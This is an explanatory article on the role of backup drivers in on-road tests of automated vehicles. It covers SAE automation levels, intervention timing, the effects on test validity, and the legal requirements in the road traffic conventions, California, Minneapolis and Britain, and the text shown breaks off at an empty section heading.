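# Backup drivers in on-road tests of automated vehicles: legal requirements, intervention thresholds and effects on results

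## What is a backup driver, and what happens when one intervenes?

A backup driver is a person who supervises an automated vehicle during a test on public roads and takes control if the vehicle cannot handle a situation. Companies, regulators and researchers also call this person a safety driver, test driver or safety operator. The backup driver usually sits in the driver's seat, with a working steering wheel and pedals, and spends most of a shift watching.

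A developer typically begins road tests with a backup driver and removes that person once it trusts the software. Testing with nobody in the driver's seat is driverless testing, even if staff support the vehicle remotely. Nuro and Uber began driverless testing in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), employees would be the next to get rides, and the companies expected to open the service to the public in early 2027.

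### Automated driving and its levels

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. This definition follows SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. The driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or route.

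Nearly all such systems work only under stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. These can include types of road, speeds, weather, time of day and a boundary on a map. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads and only in daylight. A snowstorm or a wrong turn could take a vehicle outside its domain. SAE uses the term "fallback" for the response needed when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain.

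SAE sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
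| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. At Level 3, the human may stop watching the road but must stay ready to take control when the system sends a takeover request. SAE calls this signal a "request to intervene", and UNECE, the United Nations body behind many vehicle regulations, calls it a "transition demand" in its rules on automated lane keeping. After the signal, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human gets ready.

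At Levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to respond. The system must be able to bring the vehicle by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot or should not continue. That may mean pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance for the UN's new rules on automated driving describes the expected end state as a full stop with the parking brake on. A car stopped in a live lane is still at risk, but the idea is that stopping is less risky than continuing.

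A company building a robotaxi aims for Level 4, where no occupant has any duty to intervene, but during testing it seats someone at the wheel whose job is to intervene. That person watches the road and the software and corrects the software's mistakes, which is very nearly what SAE expects of a driver at Level 2. Yet SAE International holds that a test driver does not turn a Level 4 feature into a Level 2 feature. The level describes what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, and it applies to the prototype as well. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's regulations for such tests, similarly treats a vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not a person on board is monitoring it.

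If the label depended on the human, a company could avoid the rules for automated vehicles by putting someone in the driver's seat. The convention prevents this, but it also means that the label doesn't show how well a vehicle drives today. SAE concedes that no practicable set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, treats a level and a design domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. Test vehicles carry a backup driver because nobody yet knows whether the developer can keep that promise.

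### Two kinds of road test

Developers and behavioural researchers both test automated vehicles on the road with a backup driver, but for different reasons. Developers want to know how well the vehicle drives, such as whether it detects cyclists, yields at junctions and handles roadworks. Behavioural researchers want to know how people respond to the vehicle, and the quality of its software may matter little to them as long as it behaves the same way every time.

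Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an experiment of the second sort at a crosswalk near the University of Alcalá's engineering school in Spain. Their car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. In some runs, a strip of lights on the front bumper turned from red to green as the car began to slow. The team gave questionnaires to pedestrians and passengers and measured the car's distance and speed when pedestrians decided to cross. A backup driver sat at the wheel for legal and safety reasons, hidden from pedestrians behind the sun visor, and did not touch the controls in any run. The participants knew the driver was there, and the researchers had told them that nobody on board would intervene.

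Many experiments of this sort are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person drives a vehicle that participants believe drives itself. The method is cheap and flexible, since a human can imitate a system that nobody has built yet. Izquierdo and colleagues chose real automation partly to avoid the mismatch between such staged encounters and real ones. They would have preferred an empty driver's seat, but they note that this is sometimes impossible for technical or legal reasons.

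A study has internal validity if its result is due to the claimed cause, and external validity if the result also holds outside the study. Suppose a developer reports a thousand hours without a crash and credits the software. If the backup driver braked in time on three occasions, the software was only partly responsible for that record, which is a problem of internal validity. Now suppose an experiment finds that pedestrians at a crosswalk step out sooner when they see a green light on the car's bumper, and a person is visible at the wheel in every run. The comparison between light and no light may be sound, but the experiment alone cannot establish its external validity, such as whether pedestrians would do the same in front of an empty car.

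### Who is on board, and who is connected

The backup driver is often not the only person involved in the test. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, described how the work is divided in its *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019). The term "in-vehicle fallback test driver" distinguishes the backup driver from the ordinary owner of a Level 3 car, who may wait for an alert before taking over. AVSC gives the backup driver one responsibility, to operate the vehicle safely by anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle if one occurs.

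AVSC recommends having at least two people on board for early-stage testing. The second, the co-driver, takes notes, talks to the control facility, reports the system's state and calls out hazards. The co-driver may use any equipment needed to monitor the software, while the backup driver keeps watching the road. At Alcalá, the equivalent person sat in the back.

Some companies have moved the supervising employee to the front passenger seat. Tesla did so when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August 2026. SAE's vocabulary does not fit a monitor in the passenger seat well. The monitor has a role in operating the vehicle, which a passenger does not, but cannot reach the pedals as an ordinary driver can. What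 the monitor can do in an emergency depends on the controls the company provides. A button that stops the car, for example, is of little use when the safe response is to steer or accelerate.

Other staff work remotely, and their roles differ in whether they drive the vehicle or advise its automated driving system. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time over a communications link. A remote assistant only supplies information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, and the automated driving system keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The California DMV also lets a remote assistant alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of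 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides a control centre's work between a remote operator, who helps individual vehicles out of trouble, and a fleet manager.

Advice of this kind can get a stranded vehicle moving again, but it cannot replace a person who can brake. Among remote staff, only a remote driver could act as a backup driver, and only if the link is fast and reliable enough. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials allows the safety driver to be outside the vehicle, provided that they can resume control. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines tests of the reverse arrangement, in which a human drives from a remote station and a safety driver in the car can overrule the remote driver by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel.

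### One intervention, step by step

This example uses the speeds and distances of the Alcalá experiment, although no backup driver intervened there. A car travels towards a crosswalk at 30 km/h, a little over 8 metres a second. The hazard is a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb.

If the vehicle's software normally starts braking 40 metres out, the first sign of trouble is that the car is still at full speed at 39 metres. The backup driver has to notice this, which is hard because the sign is the absence of braking.

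The driver must then judge whether the software has missed the pedestrian or is about to brake. Suppose that hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so that it needs about 5 metres to stop. The driver must have the brakes on by the time the car is 5 metres from the crosswalk, which is about 4.2 seconds after it passes the 40-metre mark. If the software normally brakes late, at 20 metres, the driver sees nothing amiss until then and has only about 1.8 seconds. The time budget is this interval between the first sign that the vehicle will not handle the situation and the last moment at which a human can still prevent harm. The driver has to notice the problem, decide what to do and move a foot within that time, and whether people can do so reliably has to be tested by experiment.

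At 30 metres, a driver cannot tell whether the software has failed or will brake at 20 metres, and may prefer to brake rather than wait. Braking then is safer if the software has failed, but it is a needless intervention if the car would have stopped safely by itself.

A backup driver intervenes by braking, steering or switching the system off, which ends automated driving. Engineers call this a disengagement. SAE allows a finished Level 4 system to delay handing over control, for instance in the middle of a tight curve, but a backup driver can hardly do the job if the system delays the handover. The UK government therefore asks that drivers in trials be able to retake control quickly and easily, and that the vehicle always show clearly which mode it is in.

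The final step is to record the intervention. The UK code recommends that an on-board recorder store data at least ten times a second, including speed, braking, steering, the driving mode and the time of any intervention. AVSC wants the crew to document every unplanned intervention, and its outcome, after the trip. In the example, the log would show that the driver braked at 30 metres and the pedestrian was unharmed, but not what the car would have done at 20 metres, because the driver had already taken over.

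Some disengagements begin instead when the system detects a fault or the edge of its design domain and issues a takeover request, to which the backup driver responds. The request shows that the software detected the problem, which is a better sign than a hazard it missed. If the driver does not respond, under the UK code the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition as far as is reasonably possible. The code also requires the driver to be ready to take over without a request. This readiness matters because the most dangerous failures are likely to be the ones the software does not detect.

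In a planned handover, automated driving ends although nothing has gone wrong, because the test is finished, the driver is due a break, or the route leaves the design domain at a point known in advance. People in the industry often call this a disengagement too, a word AVSC found so loose that it explained it once and then declined to use it. The boundaries are not always clear, since a driver who switches the system off ahead of roadworks may be following the day's plan or may have lost confidence in the software a few seconds earlier.

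This raises three questions: when the law requires a backup driver in the vehicle, when that driver should intervene, and how the driver's presence affects the results. The answers conflict because a driver who intervenes early protects the pedestrian, which is the purpose of the law, but also prevents the test from showing what the vehicle would have done.

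## Why do many jurisdictions require a backup driver?

Governments require a backup driver for several reasons. Older traffic laws were written for vehicles with drivers, regulators want to protect the public from software of unknown quality, police and courts want somebody to hold responsible, and unions want to protect drivers' jobs. An argument for requiring a backup driver in tests is often a poor argument for requiring one in commercial service, and vice versa, because the test rule applies to a prototype only until the developer has shown that it can operate without a human, while the commercial rule applies to the finished product and may be permanent.

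### The road traffic conventions

The 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna Conventions on Road Traffic set common traffic rules across countries. Article 8 of the Geneva Convention requires every vehicle to have a driver (Riigi Teataja, *Convention on Road Traffic*, 1949). Drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals".

The Vienna Convention has nearly the same rule. In the Dutch government's consolidated text (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 1968), Article 8 begins, "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." Paragraph 5 requires that driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, and paragraph 6 requires drivers to keep any activity other than driving to a minimum.

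A later addition, paragraph 5bis, covers systems that influence how a vehicle drives, but it did not remove the need for a driver. Such a system is compatible with the duty of control if it meets international rules on vehicle construction and use, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A prototype may well not meet those rules, so putting a backup driver with a working override at the controls was an easy way to keep a test within the treaty.

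Under Article 34 bis of the 1968 Convention, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international rules on vehicles, and the country's own legislation on how such vehicles operate. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). The article came into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021) in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. A truck that may lawfully drive itself in one country does not gain the right to do so in another.

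Article 34 bis allows governments to permit vehicles without a driver but does not require them to. A country can still pass legislation requiring a human in every test vehicle. If a country has no legislation on automated driving, the article does not remove the need for a driver.

The 1949 Geneva Convention has no matching amendment. *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, an article on the two conventions, notes that many regard the 1949 text as effectively unamendable, although it has more parties than the 1968 one. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* took the position that both conventions already left room for automated vehicles and that Article 34 bis only clarified this. Neither version of Article 8 specifies where the driver must be, and the UK government accepts a safety driver outside the vehicle in trials.

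The same uncertainty arises in domestic law. Minnesota has no specific rules on automated vehicles, and most of its driving laws are written as if there is a driver in the car. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that some city council members take the lack of specific rules to mean that the vehicles may operate, while a state senator who is drafting legislation takes it to mean that they may not. Older laws can explain why a country first required a backup driver, but a legislature can change those laws, so it needs another reason to keep the requirement.

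### Safety while the evidence is missing

When road tests begin, nobody knows how often the software will fail dangerously. *AB 316* (2023), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, draws on a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that finding out could take decades. In 2013, Americans suffered about one road death per 100 million miles. An automated fleet exactly as deadly as those drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without killing anyone. A developer whose vehicles had killed no one would therefore need to test them over roughly that distance to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

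The backup driver is there to keep the risk to the public acceptable while the automated system is still being tested. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's 2026 rules refers to the "critical role" of test drivers in the initial testing phase.

This argument assumes that the backup driver catches most failures, but the share they must catch depends on how often the software fails. If a vehicle has *f* failures per mile that would injure someone if nobody acted, and the backup driver catches a share *c* of them, the public faces *f* × (1 − *c*) injuries per mile. In 2013, human drivers caused about one injury every 1.3 million miles. If a prototype fails dangerously once every 10,000 miles, catching most failures is not nearly enough, because the backup driver can miss only about one in 130 before the test becomes more dangerous than ordinary driving. If the software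 improves to one such failure every million miles, catching about a quarter of them is sufficient.

Experiments on vigilance can test whether people can monitor an automated vehicle reliably enough. The committee's analysis cites a death in Tempe, Arizona, as a reason for caution about automated vehicles. The car, an Uber prototype, had a backup driver at the wheel, so the crash is also evidence against relying on backup drivers.

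The harm from each failure matters as well as the number of failures. California long barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, even for tests with a backup driver, because heavier vehicles do more damage in a collision. The DMV's 2026 rules allow them within limits.

Supporters of a human on board also point to tasks besides avoiding crashes. San Francisco's emergency managers received 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic lanes, sometimes for hours, and a person in the seat could have driven those cars away. According to the committee's analysis, truck drivers also carry fire extinguishers. These are reasonable arguments for having a human near a finished vehicle, even one whose software rarely causes a collision. The case for a human in every driver's seat is weaker, because a company could send staff to stranded vehicles, though help would arrive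 later.

### Who answers for an offence or a crash

Traffic law mostly works by holding a driver responsible. A police officer who stops a car expects to find someone who can show a licence, explain what happened and accept a ticket. The California committee's list of incidents includes one in which an automated vehicle left a police stop and drove several hundred feet at night without headlights. The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of the truck bill under discussion, argued that such vehicles complicate traffic stops and crash investigations.

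A backup driver solves the practical problem at the roadside, but the law can hold someone responsible who is not on board. Under the UK code, the organisation running a trial is always responsible for the trial's safety, even though the law also requires a safety driver. In California, a company that wants to offer a driverless service must certify, under penalty of perjury, that its vehicles can follow the rules of the road.

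Holding a company responsible only works if a regulator acts against it. The committee complained in March 2023 that the DMV had never suspended or revoked a deployment permit over a vehicle's performance, despite injuries, blocked streets and a recall. That is a good argument for stricter enforcement but a less convincing one for requiring a backup driver, who may be blamed for failures of the company's software. In the crosswalk example, a driver whose car normally brakes late has only about 1.8 seconds to act. A court can easily identify that driver, who may have had little chance of preventing the crash.

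### Jobs and the California truck bills

Between 2023 and 2025, California Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced three bills to keep a "human safety operator" in certain automated vehicles. The operator would need to be trained to run and shut off the vehicle, and to have the same qualifications as an ordinary driver of that type of vehicle.

The first, AB 316, covered vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more, both in tests and in commercial service. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), the requirement would have lasted at least five years, and legislators voted for it 105 to 6. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates backed it. The DMV did not yet allow automated trucks at all, so the bill would have limited what the DMV could permit in the future, without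 changing whether any truck then on the road had a human in it. The committee described the underlying question as whether legislators should trust the DMV to judge when a heavy vehicle could operate without a human.

Supporters openly argued for the bill on both safety and employment grounds. Aguiar-Curry warned that automated trucks could injure and kill Californians and displace much of the workforce. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). Opponents, including developers and chambers of commerce, called the bill a technology ban and argued that the legislature had already given the matter to expert agencies. One opponent, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had published a study predicting a gain of at least $6.5 billion for California's economy and 2,400 new jobs. The same study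 estimated that full adoption would put about 461,000 long-distance drivers' jobs at risk, but predicted that layoffs would come slowly and that drivers would find short-distance work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2023. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called it unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority to regulate heavy vehicles. He also told the state's labour agency to develop recommendations for limiting the effect on jobs. The following year, the legislature passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, which would have applied until at least 2030, according to Land Line's *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks* (2024). Newsom (2024) vetoed it too, noting in *AB 2286 Veto Message* that 35 other jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them.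 The bill's backers had not accepted the amendments he offered.

AB 33, the third attempt, dropped the weight limit and covered deliveries of goods to homes and businesses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* noted that this would restrict delivery services using light vehicles that the DMV already allowed to run without a driver. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7, but LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that it was moved to the Senate's inactive file on 9 September 2025.

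Aguiar-Curry objected to the word "ban", and strictly speaking she was right, since the bills would still have let a truck drive itself with an operator on board. But they would have removed much of the reason to buy an automated truck. Labour makes up roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, according to research that the Assembly committee cited, and a truck without a driver needs no rest breaks. With a mandatory operator, a company would pay for the automation and keep most of the costs that it was meant to remove.

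### The Minneapolis proposal

The same dispute arose over robotaxis in September 2026, when the Minneapolis City Council considered an ordinance requiring companies to pay a licensed driver to sit behind the wheel as a "human monitor". According to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), the ordinance would set a minimum-wage requirement and start in October 2027, a date that supporters said would give the city time to study the technology.

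Council member Robin Wonsley, who helped write the ordinance, wanted to protect the city's thousands of rideshare drivers. She also wanted more information on safety, and cited robotaxis in other cities that had caused traffic jams, obstructed first responders and passed stopped school buses. Several Uber and Lyft drivers told the council that they feared for their jobs. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, saw a benefit in cars without drivers because human drivers sometimes cancelled his rides abruptly, and he wondered whether his disability was the reason.

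The council approved the ordinance on 1 October (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*), but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. He called it "a back door ban" and thought it would provoke the state into overriding the city. Waymo objected that it would limit the company's ability to operate there. An attempt to override the veto on 15 October won seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters said they would try again.

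Waymo was already testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and had no paying customers there, so the ordinance would have changed little about those tests. Its main effect would have come later, when the company wanted to remove the driver and start selling rides.

### The case against a mandatory human

Developers think a mandatory driver removes much of the product's value. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece by a sympathetic analyst, argues that such a law "defeats the purpose of the technology". It cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, which found in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police.

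A backup driver can also make mistakes. If they brake hard unnecessarily, for example, the car behind may hit the test vehicle. Let *a* be the number of injuries per mile that such mistakes cause. The backup driver makes the vehicle safer only while *f* × *c*, the injuries prevented per mile, is greater than *a*. Better software lowers *f* but does not necessarily lower *a*, so a backup driver could eventually make a good system less safe. The IIHS result does not show that Waymo has reached that point, because it compares driverless Waymos with ordinary drivers rather than with Waymos that have a backup driver.

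Critics of the requirement can also argue that regulators eventually need evidence of how the vehicle performs without a backup driver. The IIHS could study driverless cars only because regulators had allowed companies to run them with no one in the driver's seat.

California's regulators want evidence from driverless tests, but only after tests with a human operator. The DMV's April 2025 proposal for heavy vehicles required 500,000 test miles with an operator before a company could apply for driverless testing, and another 500,000 before commercial deployment. Half a million miles is too few to prove that a truck is safe, because at the 2013 injury rate, human drivers would injure fewer than one person on average over that distance. But it is enough to expose frequent failures while an operator is there to intervene.

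Safety researchers have also warned against assuming that removing human error would prevent most crashes. In earlier work that the Assembly committee quoted, the IIHS estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes caused by human error. Preventing the rest would depend on developers programming their vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence of how safe another company's first prototype, or an 80,000-pound truck, would be. This is a strong reason to require a backup driver when tests begin, but no reason to keep one in a vehicle that already has a good driverless record.

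Under California's existing approach, the DMV decides when a test is over and the human operator can leave. AB 316 and AB 2286 would have required an operator for a minimum period, regardless of how well the trucks drove. AB 33 would have required the DMV to report by 2031, or five years after testing began, on whether legislators should remove, change or keep the requirement. The report would have had to consider employment as well as public safety, so legislators could have kept the requirement to protect jobs even if the evidence showed that the vehicles no longer needed an operator.

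## What do the current rules demand, and when may the driver's seat be empty?

California requires a backup driver in every test vehicle until the developer obtains a separate permit to test without one. The state adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must begin with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing, and only then apply to run a commercial service. In Great Britain, a company can start a supervised trial without any permit, but it needs several approvals before it can remove the supervisor.

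### Who counts as a test driver in California

California's regulations call the backup driver an "autonomous vehicle test driver". The California DMV defines this as a person physically in the driver's seat, with the right class of licence, who monitors the road, supervises the vehicle and its automated driving system, and can take over at any time. If the system fails or leaves its design domain, the test driver must be able to respond immediately. The definition covers the whole drive, including when the person is driving manually.

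The "driver's seat" here means any sitting or standing position inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the whole driving task. A test driver can therefore be an attendant standing at the controls of a shuttle, but not an engineer monitoring the software from the back of a car.

A company may not run a test vehicle on public roads without a test driver in that position unless it has a driverless testing permit. The test driver must be an employee, contractor or other person whom the company has authorised, and the company must give the DMV each driver's name and licence number. It must also certify that the driver:

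- has held a valid licence for the past three years
- has no more than one violation point on their record
- was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone
- has no conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the past ten years.

These conditions exclude people with bad driving records. But a clean record shows little about how well someone watches a car that drives itself.

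The regulations also require the test driver to know the technology's limits and to be able to drive safely in any conditions the vehicle might meet. The driver must obey traffic law in both autonomous and manual mode, except when safety requires otherwise. If the software is about to run a red light at an empty junction, the driver therefore has a legal reason to brake even though nobody is in danger.

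One duty requires the driver to have "situational awareness" of the system and the vehicle, or to be actively monitoring the vehicle and capable of taking immediate control. Read alone, the word "or" might allow a driver to be aware of the situation without being ready to act. The definition of a test driver rules this out, because it requires both supervision and the ability to take over.

Companies design their own training, but it must include behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver, who explains what the system can and cannot do. It must also teach defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The training must match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, so a company should not put a novice in its least reliable prototype. The company sends the DMV an outline of the course and reports any material change within ten business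 days.

The rules do not set a minimum number of training hours or require a test of reaction time. They are in some ways stricter about remote drivers: their training must include an assessment, and their employers must explain how they will reduce fatigue. Test drivers of heavy vehicles must follow the same limits on working hours as truck drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. The regulations do not limit shift length for test drivers of ordinary cars.

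Before road tests begin, the company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages and test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it will run. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The permit lasts two years, and the basic fee of $3,600 covers ten vehicles and twenty test drivers. During testing, the company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

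### How a company earns an empty seat in California

Before applying for a driverless testing permit, a company must complete a minimum number of miles in automated mode with a test driver on board. It must spread those miles throughout the operational design domain where it wants to run without a test driver. A company that already has a driverless permit must complete more supervised miles before it expands its operations.

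| Vehicle | Supervised miles before a first driverless permit | Supervised miles before an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle, with a top speed above 20 and up to 25 mph | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy goods vehicle, 10,001 pounds or more | 500,000, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California | 250,000, of which up to 200,000 may be outside California |

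The mileage required for a light vehicle is modest for a large developer. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days. Ten trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would need 100 days to cover 500,000 miles. They could spend 80 of those days in another state, such as Texas, but the company must give California the same reports on its out-of-state tests as on its local ones. The trucks must drive the remaining 100,000 miles in California, within the domain where they will run without a driver.

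An expansion can mean a new area, a new type of road, different hours or a new vehicle model. It can also mean raising the top speed by more than 15 mph or lifting a restriction, such as one on driving in rain. A fleet that has run without backup drivers for years may therefore need them again when the company wants to operate somewhere new. A company must also keep its supervised testing permit valid for as long as it holds the driverless one.

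Completing the miles only entitles a company to apply. The application must report the previous year's miles, crashes, hard braking and system failures, and describe what caused each failure. The regulations set no maximum number of failures. The DMV can ask for more information, consult outside experts about the safety case, and refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. This leaves much to the department's judgement, but a fixed threshold would also have problems, because 50,000 miles is far too few to measure how often a vehicle would injure someone.

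The company must certify that the vehicle meets SAE's description of Level 4 or 5 and can operate without anyone in the driver's seat. It must also arrange for staff to take over some of the backup driver's duties besides driving. Staff must monitor the vehicle's status and its communication link, answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and be able to immobilise the vehicle or have it moved. The company must publish a plan that tells police and firefighters how to approach the vehicle, switch off automated driving and get it out of the road. It must tell local authorities in writing where and when it will test, but it does not need their consent.

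Nuro and Uber reached this stage in November 2026. To charge for rides, a company needs permission for commercial deployment. The April rules require it to complete another 50,000 miles first, this time without a driver.

### Supervised trials in Britain

The British rules for supervised trials are much shorter, and most of them are advice. The 2023 version of the UK government's Code of Practice lists three legal requirements: a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". The organisation running the trial does not need a permit or a bond.

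The code does not create legal duties, but a court may consider a failure to follow it when deciding who was liable for a crash. Following it does not guarantee immunity. It recommends that the organisation prepare a safety case, publish a shortened version, and talk to the police and the road authorities before the trial starts. It also encourages local authorities that think a trial is unsuitable to suggest alternatives.

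On a public road, the safety driver needs a licence for the vehicle's category, and the code strongly recommends several years' experience of driving that category. It suggests that drivers learn the vehicle's behaviour on closed roads or test tracks, and that organisations consider having more than one person ready to take control. Organisations should set their own limits on how long people supervise per day and per session. They should also monitor whether the driver is paying attention, especially before a handover.

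Laws on driver behaviour still apply while the software is driving. For example, a safety driver may not watch a screen unless it shows information relevant to the journey. Under the code, safety drivers should also keep looking where a driver normally would, to avoid distracting other road users. This is sensible for safety, but it makes them appear to be driving when the software is in control.

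The government updated the code on 24 June 2026. According to the update note in the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the update made the requirements for safety drivers simpler and clearer, made the terminology more consistent and added new contact information. The department directs organisations whose vehicles or operations need exemptions to a separate code on authorisations. The update probably did not remove the need for a safety driver, since that comes from road traffic law. The law firm Jones Day (2026), comparing the code with the new scheme for driverless pilots, also described the code as requiring a safety driver at all times.

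### The British pilot scheme

That scheme is the alternative for companies that want nobody supervising the drive. Burges Salmon, another law firm, calls it the first lawful way to operate self-driving vehicles in Britain without a safety driver. The scheme covers England, Scotland and Wales, but not Northern Ireland, which has its own road safety legislation.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) excludes any vehicle that needs a person to control it, or to monitor it in case of an urgent danger, while the automated driving system is on. The vehicle must be able to do the whole driving task safely and lawfully without anyone watching it, so a company cannot meet this condition by moving the backup driver to a control room.

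An applicant for a passenger service generally needs three approvals:

1. A vehicle special order exempts the vehicle from rules that it cannot meet. The department expects driverless vehicles to need an exemption from the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended, which dates from 1986.
2. The Secretary of State lists the vehicle as capable of driving itself. This is a legal status under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.
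3. An automated passenger services permit replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licensing. This permit became available on 15 May 2026.

A company that carries only freight does not need the passenger permit. The vehicle must also pass normal approval and registration, which is difficult for unconventional designs. The department considers vehicles built without a driver's seat or manual controls unlikely to pass, because the approval rules still assume both. For now, a driverless taxi in Britain will probably need a driver's seat even though nobody sits in it.

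The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Assessors audit how the company manages safety, examine its safety case, and run their own checks on roads, on test tracks and in simulation. This process requires stronger evidence than a mileage requirement does, because a company can complete 50,000 miles without meeting many difficult situations. But "competent and careful" has no numerical threshold, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a vehicle meets the standard.

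Local authorities have more power here than in California. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants passenger permits on the government's behalf, but it cannot grant one for a taxi-like service unless every taxi licensing authority in the area consents. For a bus-like service, it needs the consent of any authority that controls bus franchises there. The agency must also consult the police forces concerned.

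During a pilot, the operator must notify the authorities of serious safety events within 24 hours and send certain fuller reports within 30 days. If the operator breaks the conditions of its special order, the government can revoke the order, and the vehicle may no longer run without a driver. The scheme applies only until the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes into force, which the government plans for late 2027.

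### Why London's first service kept its drivers

Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, more than three months after driverless permits became available. Every car had a driver because the companies had chosen to license the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Under that system, a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process for a driverless permit.

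Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis and private hire vehicles, approved up to 15 cars for the one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Customers who request certain types of Uber may get one of the cars at no extra cost, and can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives.

The driver in these cars works as a backup driver but has to sit in the driver's seat because of taxi licensing rules. The trialling code alone would allow the supervisor to be elsewhere. The arrangement also lets the companies charge for rides while a human supervises, which California does not allow under a testing permit. Because the driver's presence follows from the licence the companies applied for, an observer cannot infer from it that the software still needs a driver.

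London's politicians want more control over when cars may operate without a driver. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and emergency services as criteria for consenting to a driverless service. The committee behind it wants the government to let Transport for London (TfL) issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). On 1 November, Uber and Wayve's cars still had licensed drivers.

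### How other jurisdictions compare

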